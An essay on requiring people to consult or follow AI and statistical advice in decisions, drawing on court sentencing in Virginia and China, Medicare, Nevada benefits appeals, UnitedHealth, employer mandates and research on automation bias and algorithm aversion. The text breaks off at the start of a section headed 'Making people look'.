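# Requiring people to use AI advice in decisions: the arguments for and against

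## What it means to require people to use AI advice

A requirement to use AI advice obliges a person to look at the output of an AI system, or of a simpler statistical tool, before making a decision. These rules now apply to judges, child-welfare workers and office staff, and they vary widely in how much freedom they leave. They all differ from full automation because a person still makes the decision, rather than a machine's output taking effect without human intervention.

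Felony sentencing in Virginia is a clear example of such a requirement. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* (2023), the judge in almost every felony case must have completed worksheets before passing sentence. A probation officer usually fills them in. The worksheets turn facts about the offence and the offender's record into a recommended range of punishment. For some nonviolent offenders, they add a statistical risk score, which is used to recommend for or against an alternative to prison. The judge must consider the recommendation and state on the record that they have done so. They may impose a sentence above or below the range, but must file a written explanation. The defendant cannot appeal on the ground that the judge skipped any of these steps.

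Calling a worksheet "AI" stretches the word, but researchers already use it that loosely. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most risk tools in criminal justice use old statistical methods. The only machine-learning system they could find in real use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. The difference between older tools and machine learning matters less than one might expect in the debate over requiring people to use AI advice, because the same two questions arise with a points table and a large language model: how often the advice is right, and what people do with it.

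### Degrees of compulsion

The mildest arrangement is advice on request, where people can ask a tool for advice if they want it. Advice always shown is slightly stronger, because the advice appears automatically, though nobody has to read it. The two can have very similar effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about films, let them decline to answer, and gave some of them an AI whose answers were nearly always wrong. With no money at stake, people without the AI declined about a third of the time, compared with 2 percent for people who could request advice and 1 percent for people who saw it automatically. People who could choose requested advice on more than five of the six questions, so showing it automatically could add little.

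A requirement to consult AI advice means that a person must look at the advice before deciding, but may then ignore it. Turning an option into a requirement can take only a small change in wording. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot experiment, one group read that they "may" use a generative AI tool while working through an ethical dilemma. Another group read that they "must", and were told to do so before writing their final response. The instructions were otherwise the same. Such a requirement is hard to enforce, because a judge can glance at a worksheet for two seconds and then state on the record that they considered it.

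Under a requirement to explain departures, only a person who decides against the advice must record reasons. A Virginia judge must explain in writing any sentence outside the recommended range, but not a sentence within it, however poorly the recommendation fits the case. The extra work may deter good overrides (decisions that go against the AI's advice) as well as careless ones.

Some organisations require people to get permission, as well as give reasons, before rejecting the AI's advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the county's tool labelled calls with the highest scores "mandatory screen-in", but workers could leave such a call uninvestigated if a supervisor approved.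 Workers investigated only 66 percent of the calls with this label.

If people are required to follow AI advice, it determines the decision except in narrow cases. For example, a legislature could bar judges from imprisoning nonviolent offenders whose AI risk score is low, unless the offender had broken the terms of an earlier release. The judge would still sign the order, but would decide only whether the exception applied.

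### Who compels whom

The most visible way to require people to use AI is by statute, which applies most naturally to officials such as judges. Employers can impose their own requirements without a statute. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), some workplaces require employees to use a set number of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. These quotas don't require employees to consult AI on any particular decision, so an employee can meet one by having the AI rewrite emails and still make the important decisions without it.

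Professionals face subtler pressure to use AI advice. A health insurer could refuse to pay for a scan unless the doctor had first consulted a decision tool. The doctor could legally skip the tool but would have a financial reason to use it. The threat of a lawsuit can have a similar effect without any rule. Doctors who expect a court to ask why they didn't consult the tool will consult it. But if they also expect to be asked why they disagreed with it, they will think hard before disagreeing, and the threat then comes close to a requirement to follow the tool's advice.

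The least familiar proposal is to require legislators and voters to use AI advice. A parliament's rules of procedure could require members to receive an AI assessment of each bill before they vote on it, and a state could send such an assessment to every voter before a referendum. When the ballot is secret, however, the state or parliament could hardly require more than consulting the advice, because it can't demand written reasons for a secret vote.

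### How people misuse advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions describe what happened but give little information about why. Several other terms in the field refer to tendencies that lead people to make one of these errors.

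Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It causes errors of omission, when a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. Automation complacency is the decline in checking that occurs when people use a system that is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and novices when people had to attend to several tasks at once, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is a problem for any rule that tells people to consult the machine and then think for themselves, because it relies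 on an instruction to prevent that bias.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the tendency its name and reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many chose the human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better.

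Automation bias and algorithm aversion may occur in different kinds of work. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the truth at the time. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasting, such as predicting sales or which defendants will be rearrested, where every forecaster makes some mistakes and the machine's are easy to see. If that pattern holds, over-reliance is the greater risk when a hospital requires its staff to consult a tool, while a court with the same rule has more reason to worry that judges will ignore the advice.

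Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine's help. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where a trainee fails to acquire the ability because the AI does the work that would have taught it, and from "mis-skilling", where a clinician learns the AI's errors as if they were correct.

### The arithmetic of a hundred cases

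Much of the dispute over compulsion depends on a simple calculation. Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 62, only the AI is right on 18, only the person is right on 8, and both are wrong on the other 12. Working alone, the person scores 70 and the AI scores 80.

Now the person must look at the AI's answer before deciding. In 74 cases the two agree, and if people keep an answer that the machine has just confirmed, nothing changes there. Everything turns on the 26 disagreements. Let *r* be the share of the 18 sound corrections that the person accepts, and let *w* be the share of the 8 pieces of wrong advice that the person accepts. The pair then scores

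62 + 18*r* + 8(1 − *w*).

| Share of sound corrections accepted (*r*) | Share of wrong advice accepted (*w*) | Score of the pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 62 + 10.8 + 4.8 = 77.6 | Better than the person alone, worse than the AI alone |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 62 + 14.4 + 6.4 = 82.8 | Better than either alone |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 62 + 7.2 + 0.8 = 70 | No gain over the person alone |

A person who consults the AI but stays free to disagree gains 18*r* answers by accepting sound corrections and loses 8*w* by accepting wrong advice, so consulting beats deciding alone if 18*r* exceeds 8*w*. Under obedience, the person accepts all the advice and scores 80. Compared with obedience, consulting gains 8(1 − *w*) answers when the person overrides wrong advice and loses 18(1 − *r*) when the person overrides sound advice. Consulting therefore beats obedience only if 8(1 − *w*) exceeds 18(1 − *r*).

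With these numbers, anyone who accepts more than four-ninths of the sound corrections does better with the advice than without it, even if they also accept all the wrong advice. Doing better than someone who always follows the advice is much harder. A person who accepts 40 percent of the wrong advice, for example, must accept over 73 percent of the sound corrections. The same experiment can therefore support the view that requiring people to consult the advice is better than giving them none, and that requiring them to follow it is better still.

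To clear the higher bar, a person must be able to tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't, and who accepts the same proportion *a* of right and wrong advice, scores 70 + 10*a*, which reaches its maximum of 80 only if they accept everything. How often people follow advice is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer in 13 of the 26 disagreements. The pair scores 83 if the AI is right in all 13, but 67 if it is wrong in 8 of them. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people who follow a 66.7-percent-accurate AI exactly 66.7 percent of the time can be correct anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent of the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the loss into two parts, one from following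 the AI too much or too little and one from failing to tell when to follow it.

Accepting wrong advice is not necessarily careless. In the example, the AI is right in 18 of the 26 cases where it and the person disagree. A person who has no other clue about which of them is right should side with the AI every time, and will then accept all 8 pieces of wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) grades reliance on strategy as well as on outcome. Those 8 acceptances count as over-reliance when graded on outcome but as appropriate when graded on strategy, because the person deferred to the adviser with the better expected performance.

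Researchers can estimate *r* and *w* if they record what a person would have decided without the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had participants classify fictitious patients from their symptoms alone, then classify them again after seeing the AI's answer. Their measure of "relative AI-reliance" corresponds to *r*, and their "relative self-reliance" to 1 − *w*. If a rule puts the advice on the screen first, there is no such record, and an employer or court system will struggle to find out whether its requirement works. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice only about 38 to 40 percent of the time. That would put *w* near 0.6, or somewhat lower, since the figure may include cases that the person would have got wrong unaided. If *w* is 0.6, consulting helps once *r* passes 0.27 and beats obedience only once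 *r* passes 0.82.

The calculation makes two assumptions that may not hold in real decisions. The first is that someone can eventually tell which answer was right. In court that is often impossible. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have offended if released, and a judge who departs from a risk score may agree about the risk but be weighing deterrence or just punishment. The second assumption is that every error matters equally. If each of the 8 cases that only the person gets right mattered three times as much as each of the 18 that only the AI gets right, obeying the AI would gain 18 and lose 24, and the person would do better alone.

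The counts can also change once a rule is in force. Complacency raises *w* and aversion lowers *r*, but deskilling reduces what the person knows. Suppose that after a few years of required use, the person gets wrong half of the 8 cases that only they used to get right. Their unaided score drops from 70 to 66. A pair that accepts 80 percent of sound corrections and 20 percent of wrong advice drops from 82.8 to 79.6, just below the AI's own score.

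## Requirements that already exist and how they have fared

Courts, a federal health programme, a state benefits office and some companies have required people to use AI or statistical advice, or have tried to. The important details in each case are who must do what, what disagreeing with the advice entails, and how the rule worked in practice. Several of these requirements are weaker, or at least less certain, than their reputation suggests.

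### Chinese courts

People who debate AI in the law often cite China, where judges supposedly must consult AI on every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its recommendation. Such a rule would apply to a large caseload, since Chinese courts accepted about 37.5 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025, according to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026).

The claim comes from a 2022 South China Morning Post report, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, in which Chen wrote that AI had a role in every verdict. The report drew on *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*, a journal article by Xu Jianfeng, Sun and colleagues (2022). Xu directed the information centre of the Supreme People's Court, China's top court. The article is an engineering paper about how to join up tens of thousands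 of separately built information systems. Its English text contains no rule that judges must consult AI or explain why they reject its advice. The closest passage only describes software that "can provide judges with intelligent assistance" through most of a case, by cataloguing files, recommending legal provisions and similar cases, helping to draft documents and correcting errors in them.

The newspaper also differs from the English article on simpler matters. Xu and colleagues put the saving at more than 30 percent of judges' clerical work, but the newspaper reported over a third of a judge's average workload. They estimated that the public had saved travel costs worth 200,000 person-years, which the newspaper reported as 1.7 billion working hours. Those two figures match only if a working year has about 8,760 hours, which is every hour of the year. The article also exists in Chinese,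 and the reporter may have used that version or other material. Still, these discrepancies make the newspaper report poor evidence for the wording of a legal duty.

A uniform national rule would also have been hard to apply through software in 2022, because courts at each level paid for, built and managed their own systems. Xu and colleagues treat that separation as the central engineering problem.

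There was a real national requirement in force at the time, but it was narrower. The Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises guidance under which, since July 31, 2020, judges have had to search for similar past cases in four situations:

- someone has proposed sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee;
- the principles for deciding the case are unclear or unsettled;
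- a court president or division head orders a search;
- "other relevant circumstances" apply.

The judge handling the case must carry out the search and is responsible for its accuracy. If the search finds one of the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases", the judge should refer to it, unless later law conflicts with it. Judges may choose whether to refer to other past cases. When a litigant or prosecutor cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it referred to that case, and why.

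This is a requirement to consult precedent. AI is relevant because software often does the searching, and so influences which past cases a judge sees. The last of the four situations is vague enough for a court to apply the duty broadly, but the guidance doesn't impose it on every case.

In December 2022, some months after the newspaper report, the Supreme People's Court issued *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), usually translated as the Opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts. Article 5 is close to the opposite of the popular claim. Under it, AI may never replace a judge, however far the technology develops, and users may choose whether to take its help and stop using it at any time. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) reported on the same document, but the duty in its headline is for courts to build the systems, and judges remain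 free not to use them.

A national rule of the kind the newspaper described is therefore unproven, and it would be hard to reconcile with the court's own guidance. But that guidance works as a policy guideline and is not an enforceable regulation, according to the University of Oxford's *China* (2025), an online survey of AI in criminal justice. A judge whose court president insists on the tool may have little basis for refusing.

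#### Warnings when a judgment deviates

Article 10 of the same guidance also encourages courts to use AI for early warnings about rulings that deviate from the expected range. Such warnings can restrict judges more than any duty to read advice. The Diplomat (2019) had already reported that some courts were trying out an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differed significantly from those in similar cases. Yang (2021), in *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*, listed such warnings among the top court's measures for making judgments more uniform.

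In Jiangsu province, the high court's platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the judge's sentence differs from it. The University of Oxford survey reports that the platform issues a warning when the difference passes a fixed threshold. A judge who doesn't ask for a recommendation could still have the sentence compared with one. Article 5's right to opt out may not prevent this, because the same article allows AI results to inform both trials and their supervision.

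In the opinion piece *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, Svetlicinii (2022), a law professor in Macau, wrote that a warning would require the judge to explain the inconsistency. Luo (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, based on fieldwork on the courts and a study of their documents. Luo found that judges must justify a deviation to the court's leadership before they can proceed, and that some platforms automatically propose a "correction". One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

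Luo names few of the courts, so it is impossible to tell how many work this way. Elsewhere, judges appear to be free to disagree with the software. The University of Oxford survey describes sentencing software for drunk-driving cases that shows the average sentence in similar past cases, which the judge may disregard. It also notes that some courts are better equipped than others. Some Chinese courts therefore require judges to explain departures from the advice of some tools, which is much less than is popularly claimed but more than the official guidance would suggest.

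It also matters who receives the explanation. A Virginia judge who departs from the sentencing worksheet files reasons with the case. In the courts that Luo describes, judges explain themselves to their court's leaders before issuing the judgment. Court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). Even a short explanation can be a heavy burden when it goes to a superior, and political control of the courts adds to that burden.

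#### What the 2026 statement settles

The court's president, Zhang Jun, delivered that work report to legislators on March 9, 2026. He said that the courts would develop AI assistance for trials steadily and prudently, that it would remain "assistive", and that only judges could bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) presented the passage on AI as a red line.

Making judges solely responsible for their decisions settles who answers for a bad judgment, but not whether judges must look at the advice, because a judge can be required to read a recommendation and still take all the blame for the result. Sole responsibility can even make overriding less attractive. A judge who ignores a warning and is wrong has a record of having ignored it, which makes them easier to blame than if they had made the same error by following the usual pattern, as many other judges do.

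The work report also describes a single national platform on which all courts are to handle their cases, meant to extend supervision to every stage of every case. An annex presents this as a shift from checking judges' work afterwards to warning them while a case is under way. That passage does not require judges to consult AI, but such a platform would make it much easier to spread warnings like Jiangsu's to courts that lack them.

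#### Results from Shanghai

Shanghai's "206" system assists prosecutors and judges throughout a criminal case. It recommends a sentence based on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, obtained data from the city's prosecution service. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations when prosecutors had used the AI, and 65.6 percent when they had not. Cases with AI assistance also took 23 percent less time.

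The higher acceptance rate measures how often judges agreed with prosecutors, not whether the system's figures were right. Prosecutors may have used the system more in routine cases, where judges would have agreed with them anyway. Judges can also use the system, and a prosecutor and a judge who both start from its figure will tend to agree whether or not the figure is right. We therefore cannot use these data to calculate *r* or *w* from the worked example above.

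Wu and Lin also found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts of the case gave them reason to and no rule forbade it. Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This would also let a court estimate *r* and *w*.

The system also affects people who never asked for its advice. Prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence while negotiating a guilty plea, and plea cases now make up 87 percent of criminal cases in China. The defendant then decides whether to plead guilty based partly on the AI's advice. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecution is using it.

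### Medicare scans

The United States put a requirement to consult into health law but failed to make it work. In 2014 Congress passed a law covering advanced scans, including CT, MRI, PET and nuclear medicine, for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains how the scheme was meant to work.

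A doctor ordering one of these scans, or a staff member acting under the doctor's direction, would have to consult approved software at the time of the order. The software would compare the order with "appropriate use criteria", guidelines on when a scan is worthwhile. It would then report that the order met the criteria, that it did not, or that no criteria covered the patient's condition. The rule applied in doctors' offices, hospital outpatient departments (including emergency departments), surgical centres and independent testing centres. The duty had the same form as a duty to consult an AI, although the criteria did not use machine learning.

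A doctor could order the scan whatever the software reported, and a single override would carry no penalty. But a habit of overriding could make a doctor an outlier in ordering patterns, and outliers would eventually need prior authorisation, meaning that Medicare would have to approve their scans in advance.

This arrangement is less demanding than requiring reasons every time, and it allows for the occasional patient who doesn't fit the criteria. But it counts disagreements without checking which were right, so a specialist who sees unusual patients could look much like a careless doctor who orders too many scans. The agency would have had to tell the two apart, but it never published its method for identifying outliers.

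Failing to consult the software carried a more direct penalty. Once the scheme was fully in force, Medicare could refuse to pay for a scan if the claim lacked proof of the consultation. Whoever performed the scan, usually a radiologist or a hospital, filed that claim and could lose the money because someone else had not consulted the software.

The penalties never began. From July 2018 to the end of 2019, doctors took part voluntarily. A testing period began in January 2020, during which Medicare paid claims even if the consultation data were missing. CMS extended that period in July 2020 because of the pandemic. In November 2021 it postponed full operation until January 2023 or the first January after the public health emergency ended, whichever came later, and in 2023 it extended the testing period indefinitely. In November 2023 it announced that it would pause the programme and rescind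 the regulations from January 1, 2024. CMS no longer approves software for the scheme and has told providers to stop putting consultation data on their claims. As of March 2026 it had given no date for a restart. The 2014 law remains in place because CMS can't repeal an act of Congress.

In the rule that announced the pause, the agency mainly blamed the law's requirement that providers report each consultation on the claim in real time. A doctor in one practice had to send proof of the consultation to a hospital or imaging centre elsewhere, which had to enter it correctly before Medicare could process the claim. The agency could not find a reliable way to do this, and worried that mistakes would delay patients' scans or leave patients to pay for them.

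The programme collapsed over billing problems after nearly ten years of preparation, before anyone could test whether compulsion makes doctors order fewer needless scans. It did show how much a requirement to consult depends on proof that the consultation took place. Virginia avoids most of this trouble because the judge who consults the worksheet also supplies the proof.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

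In Nevada, a person who is denied unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. In 2024 the state's employment department arranged for Google to supply a generative AI system that reads the hearing transcript and drafts the ruling. The referee reviews the draft and still makes the decision, but disagreeing with the draft triggers an inquiry.

A department that wants to improve its software has good reason to hold an inquiry, because it needs to know where the drafts went wrong and referees are the people most likely to notice. But a referee with a long list of hearings may prefer to accept a draft, because that ends the matter, while rejecting it brings more work and an awkward conversation about who made the mistake. The inquiry could improve the software or discourage referees from rejecting drafts, depending on who conducts it and what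 they do with the result.

An inquiry triggered only by disagreement with the AI will also miss the errors that matter most. The worked example has 8 cases in which the AI is wrong and the person would have been right. A referee who accepts 60 percent of the wrong drafts would accept about five of these without being questioned, and would be questioned only about the three or so correctly rejected. The department could correct for this by also checking a random sample of the drafts that referees accepted.

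Nevada's system also supplies more of the decision than a risk score does. A score gives the decision-maker a number and leaves the reasoning to them, whereas a draft ruling supplies the conclusion, the findings of fact and the wording. A referee who disagrees has to replace most of the document, so even without an inquiry, overriding the draft would take longer than signing it.

### Predicted lengths of stay at UnitedHealth

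A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns an alleged requirement much closer to making people obey the AI. The case involves Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. After a hospital stay, many older patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days each patient would need.

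The families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that the company told employees to keep stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says that the prediction is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

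A margin of 1 percent leaves almost no room for judgment, since it comes to less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could not have approved a single extra day without missing it. If it applied to an employee's average across many patients, one patient could get an extra day only if another lost one. Either way, the employee would still have made the decision on paper, but the target would in effect have required them to follow the algorithm, even without a written rule.

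The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90 percent of their appeals, and the plaintiffs treat this as the algorithm's error rate. But by their account only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure can't be applied to all denials. The reversals suggest that some denials were wrong and that employees let them through, but they don't show how many of the other denials were wrong.

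In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaces the state laws behind them. The two remaining claims were that UnitedHealth broke its contract with patients and that it breached its duty to deal with them in good faith. The contract claim is based on a promise in plan documents that clinical staff or physicians would make decisions. The judge did not find that the 1 percent target existed or that the algorithm had replaced the people named in the documents.

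### Employers

Most of the AI mandates that spread through companies in 2025 and 2026 require employees to produce code, text or analysis with AI's help, not to take its advice on decisions, and evidence about one kind of mandate doesn't transfer easily to the other. Under an output mandate, an employee can ask for a draft and throw it away, and the employer's usage figures will look the same as if the employee had used every word. Employees are penalized for not using the tool but not for overriding it, because nobody records overrides.

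The language-learning company Duolingo is the clearest case of a company imposing a mandate and then withdrawing it. On April 28, 2025, its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would assess employees on their use of AI. Munis (2026), in *'I'm not going to force you'*, reports that some longtime customers then said they were deleting the app. Their anger wasn't only about performance reviews, because the same announcement said that AI would replace contractors. Munis also reports that employees began to ask whether management wanted them to use AI for its own sake.

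By April 2026 von Ahn had dropped the metric. He said in a podcast interview that doing the job as well as possible mattered most, and that he would not force people to use AI where it didn't help. He said of the old policy that "we're trying to just push something that in some cases did not fit". This is one executive's account of his own reversal, and it includes no figures on whether the work got better or worse under either policy. But his complaint is specific. He thought the company was measuring AI use when it cared about the result.

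Other companies have continued to reward AI use. Until recently, Meta had a leaderboard, set up by employees, of its 250 heaviest users of AI tokens. Employees can easily climb such a ranking by giving the AI pointless or long-winded tasks. Because companies generally pay for AI by the token, the ranking also costs the employer money and rewards the most expensive way of working. The token and time quotas in the Washington Post's report on workplace mandates have the same flaw, but they also bind people who would have ignored a leaderboard.

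Omnisend, a marketing software company, tied its rewards to results. Munis reports that it planned raises of 2 to 4 percent for outstanding users of AI. It would judge them on the time and money they saved, on tangible outcomes, and on how widely colleagues adopted their methods. An employee who used many tokens to no purpose would do badly on the first two measures. The scheme still favours AI over other ways of saving time, because an employee who found a quicker method without AI would earn no raise for it.

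Employees can also quietly ignore a requirement instead of complaining about it. In a global survey by WalkMe, which is owned by SAP, more than a third of employees said they had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take them longer. WalkMe sells software that helps companies get staff to use their technology, so it has an interest in finding that they don't. Still, the employees' reason is sensible, because they know which tasks AI slows down and a company-wide quota doesn't account for this.

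A rule that requires people to use AI to produce work also exposes them to AI advice when the work is itself a decision. A manager who must use AI for written work, and who asks it to draft a performance review or rank job applicants, receives a judgment about people along with the text. The employer wrote the rule to speed up paperwork and never ordered the manager to take advice on whom to promote, but accepting the AI's draft is less trouble than rewriting it.

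## The case for requiring people to consult AI

A requirement to consult AI makes people look at advice that they could have looked at anyway, so its defenders must explain why merely offering the advice would not be enough. The argument for individual decisions has three premises, drawn from psychology and philosophy:

1. For many kinds of prediction, a statistical formula is at least as accurate as an expert.
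2. People who are free to leave such advice unused often do so, and their decisions are worse as a result.
3. Officials and professionals make decisions that affect other people, so it is fair to make them look at advice that would improve those decisions.

A separate argument, from the researcher Carl Shulman, concerns governments. Shulman expects trusted public AI advice to change what voters blame their leaders for.

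### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of formulas, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations. Dietvorst and colleagues report that the formulas did better. Even a simple formula can do better than experts. In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview *When People Don’t Trust Algorithms*, Berkeley Dietvorst describes a model that the psychologist Robyn Dawes built to predict how students would rank against each other. The model gave equal weight to four or five variables, such as grades and test scores, and averaged them, but it still predicted performance significantly better than admissions experts did.

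The best-known comparison of formulas with experts, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) compared statistical predictions with those of mental health practitioners across 67 studies and found "a somewhat greater accuracy" for the statistical methods.

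So formulas rarely do worse than people, but they often do only as well, which makes the case for consulting them weaker. In the earlier example, where the AI scored 80 and the person 70, someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad still gained by accepting it. Suppose instead that both score 70, and that each is right on 12 cases that the other gets wrong. Someone who accepts a share *r* of the AI's sound corrections and a share *w* of its wrong advice gains 12*r* correct answers and loses 12*w*. Consulting the AI helps only if *r* is greater than *w*, so the person must have some ability to tell when the advice is wrong.

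These studies also compared a formula's predictions with an expert's, and did not test the effect of requiring the expert to consult the formula. They show that the advice is often good, which is only part of the case for requiring people to consult it. Because the studies cover predictions with recorded outcomes, they give little assurance about a language model's advice on a policy that nobody has tried.

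Part of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same risks independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55 percent of their average, about five times what most executives had expected.

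The book splits error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose a patient will spend 10 days in hospital, and two doctors predict 6 and 14. Their average is right, so their bias is zero, but their mean squared error is 16. A formula that always predicts 12 has a bias of 2 days and no noise, so its mean squared error is only 4. If the doctors see the formula's answer and each moves halfway towards it, they predict 9 and 13. Their mean squared error falls to 5, so they get most of the formula's benefit without having to follow it.

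People gain nothing from AI advice if it never changes their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions. Equally defensible models can give the same applicant different scores, and the experiment found that these arbitrary differences largely did not change expert readers' decisions. That is reassuring if readers ignored only the arbitrary part of a score, but they can't easily tell which part is arbitrary, and the result would be the same if they paid little attention to the scores at all.

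### Advice left unused

The evidence that people neglect good advice comes mainly from research on algorithm aversion. The first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) is the most useful for this debate because one of its groups worked under something close to a requirement to consult.

The 288 participants, who were 22 years old on average, estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same facts about thousands of students, and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups with different rules for using the model.

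| Rule for using the model | Share who chose the model | Average distance from the model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Use it for all 20 forecasts, unchanged, or not at all | 32% | 18.7 percentiles, in forecasts made without seeing the model's |
| Use it, but overrule up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 10.6, on the 10 forecasts open to change |
| Use it, but adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 |
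| See every forecast and use it as much or as little as they like | No choice offered | 8.2 |

People in the last group saw the model's forecast every time and could give any forecast they wanted. They made smaller errors than the people who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all, and nobody's average error was more than 28 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues think that seeing the forecasts anchored people and so prevented very large mistakes. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 1,040 people recruited online ranked American states by their number of airline passengers.

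This is good evidence that showing people advice and leaving them free to decide can work. It is weaker evidence for requiring people to consult it, because the comparison group couldn't open the tool when they wanted and use it as they pleased, as people ordinarily can. They had to choose between following the model on every case and never seeing it. Many who chose never to see it might have looked if they hadn't had to commit to following it.

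People also vary in how much they neglect advice. In six experiments, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Participants in the film quiz described earlier also asked for the AI's advice on most questions, even when they didn't have to. A requirement to consult AI would therefore change little for people who already do so routinely, but it has more to offer judges, doctors and other experts who trust their own judgment.

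But those experts can look at the advice and still reject it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County saw the risk score on their screens and left about a third of the "mandatory" calls uninvestigated. A requirement to consult can get people to look at the advice, but it does nothing directly about those who disagree with it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists several reasons people reject algorithms, including a wish for control, moral or emotional qualms, and a belief that people have unique skills. Someone who objects on moral grounds to scoring defendants will still object after reading the score.

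Compulsory consultation could make people more averse to AI advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found in their 2015 experiments that people can turn against an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, even when they have also seen it do better than a person. Requiring people to consult AI on every case would regularly expose them to its mistakes, at least in jobs where they learn how cases turn out. An employer could counter this by showing staff their own error rate beside the AI's, though the experiments suggest that the comparison alone won't persuade everyone.

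Some people who reject a formula may be deliberately taking a risk. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who found that people will accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts in return for a higher chance of very good ones. Someone is free to take that risk with their own sales forecast, but a parole board that takes it is risking other people's liberty and safety, which makes the third premise relevant.

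### Making people look

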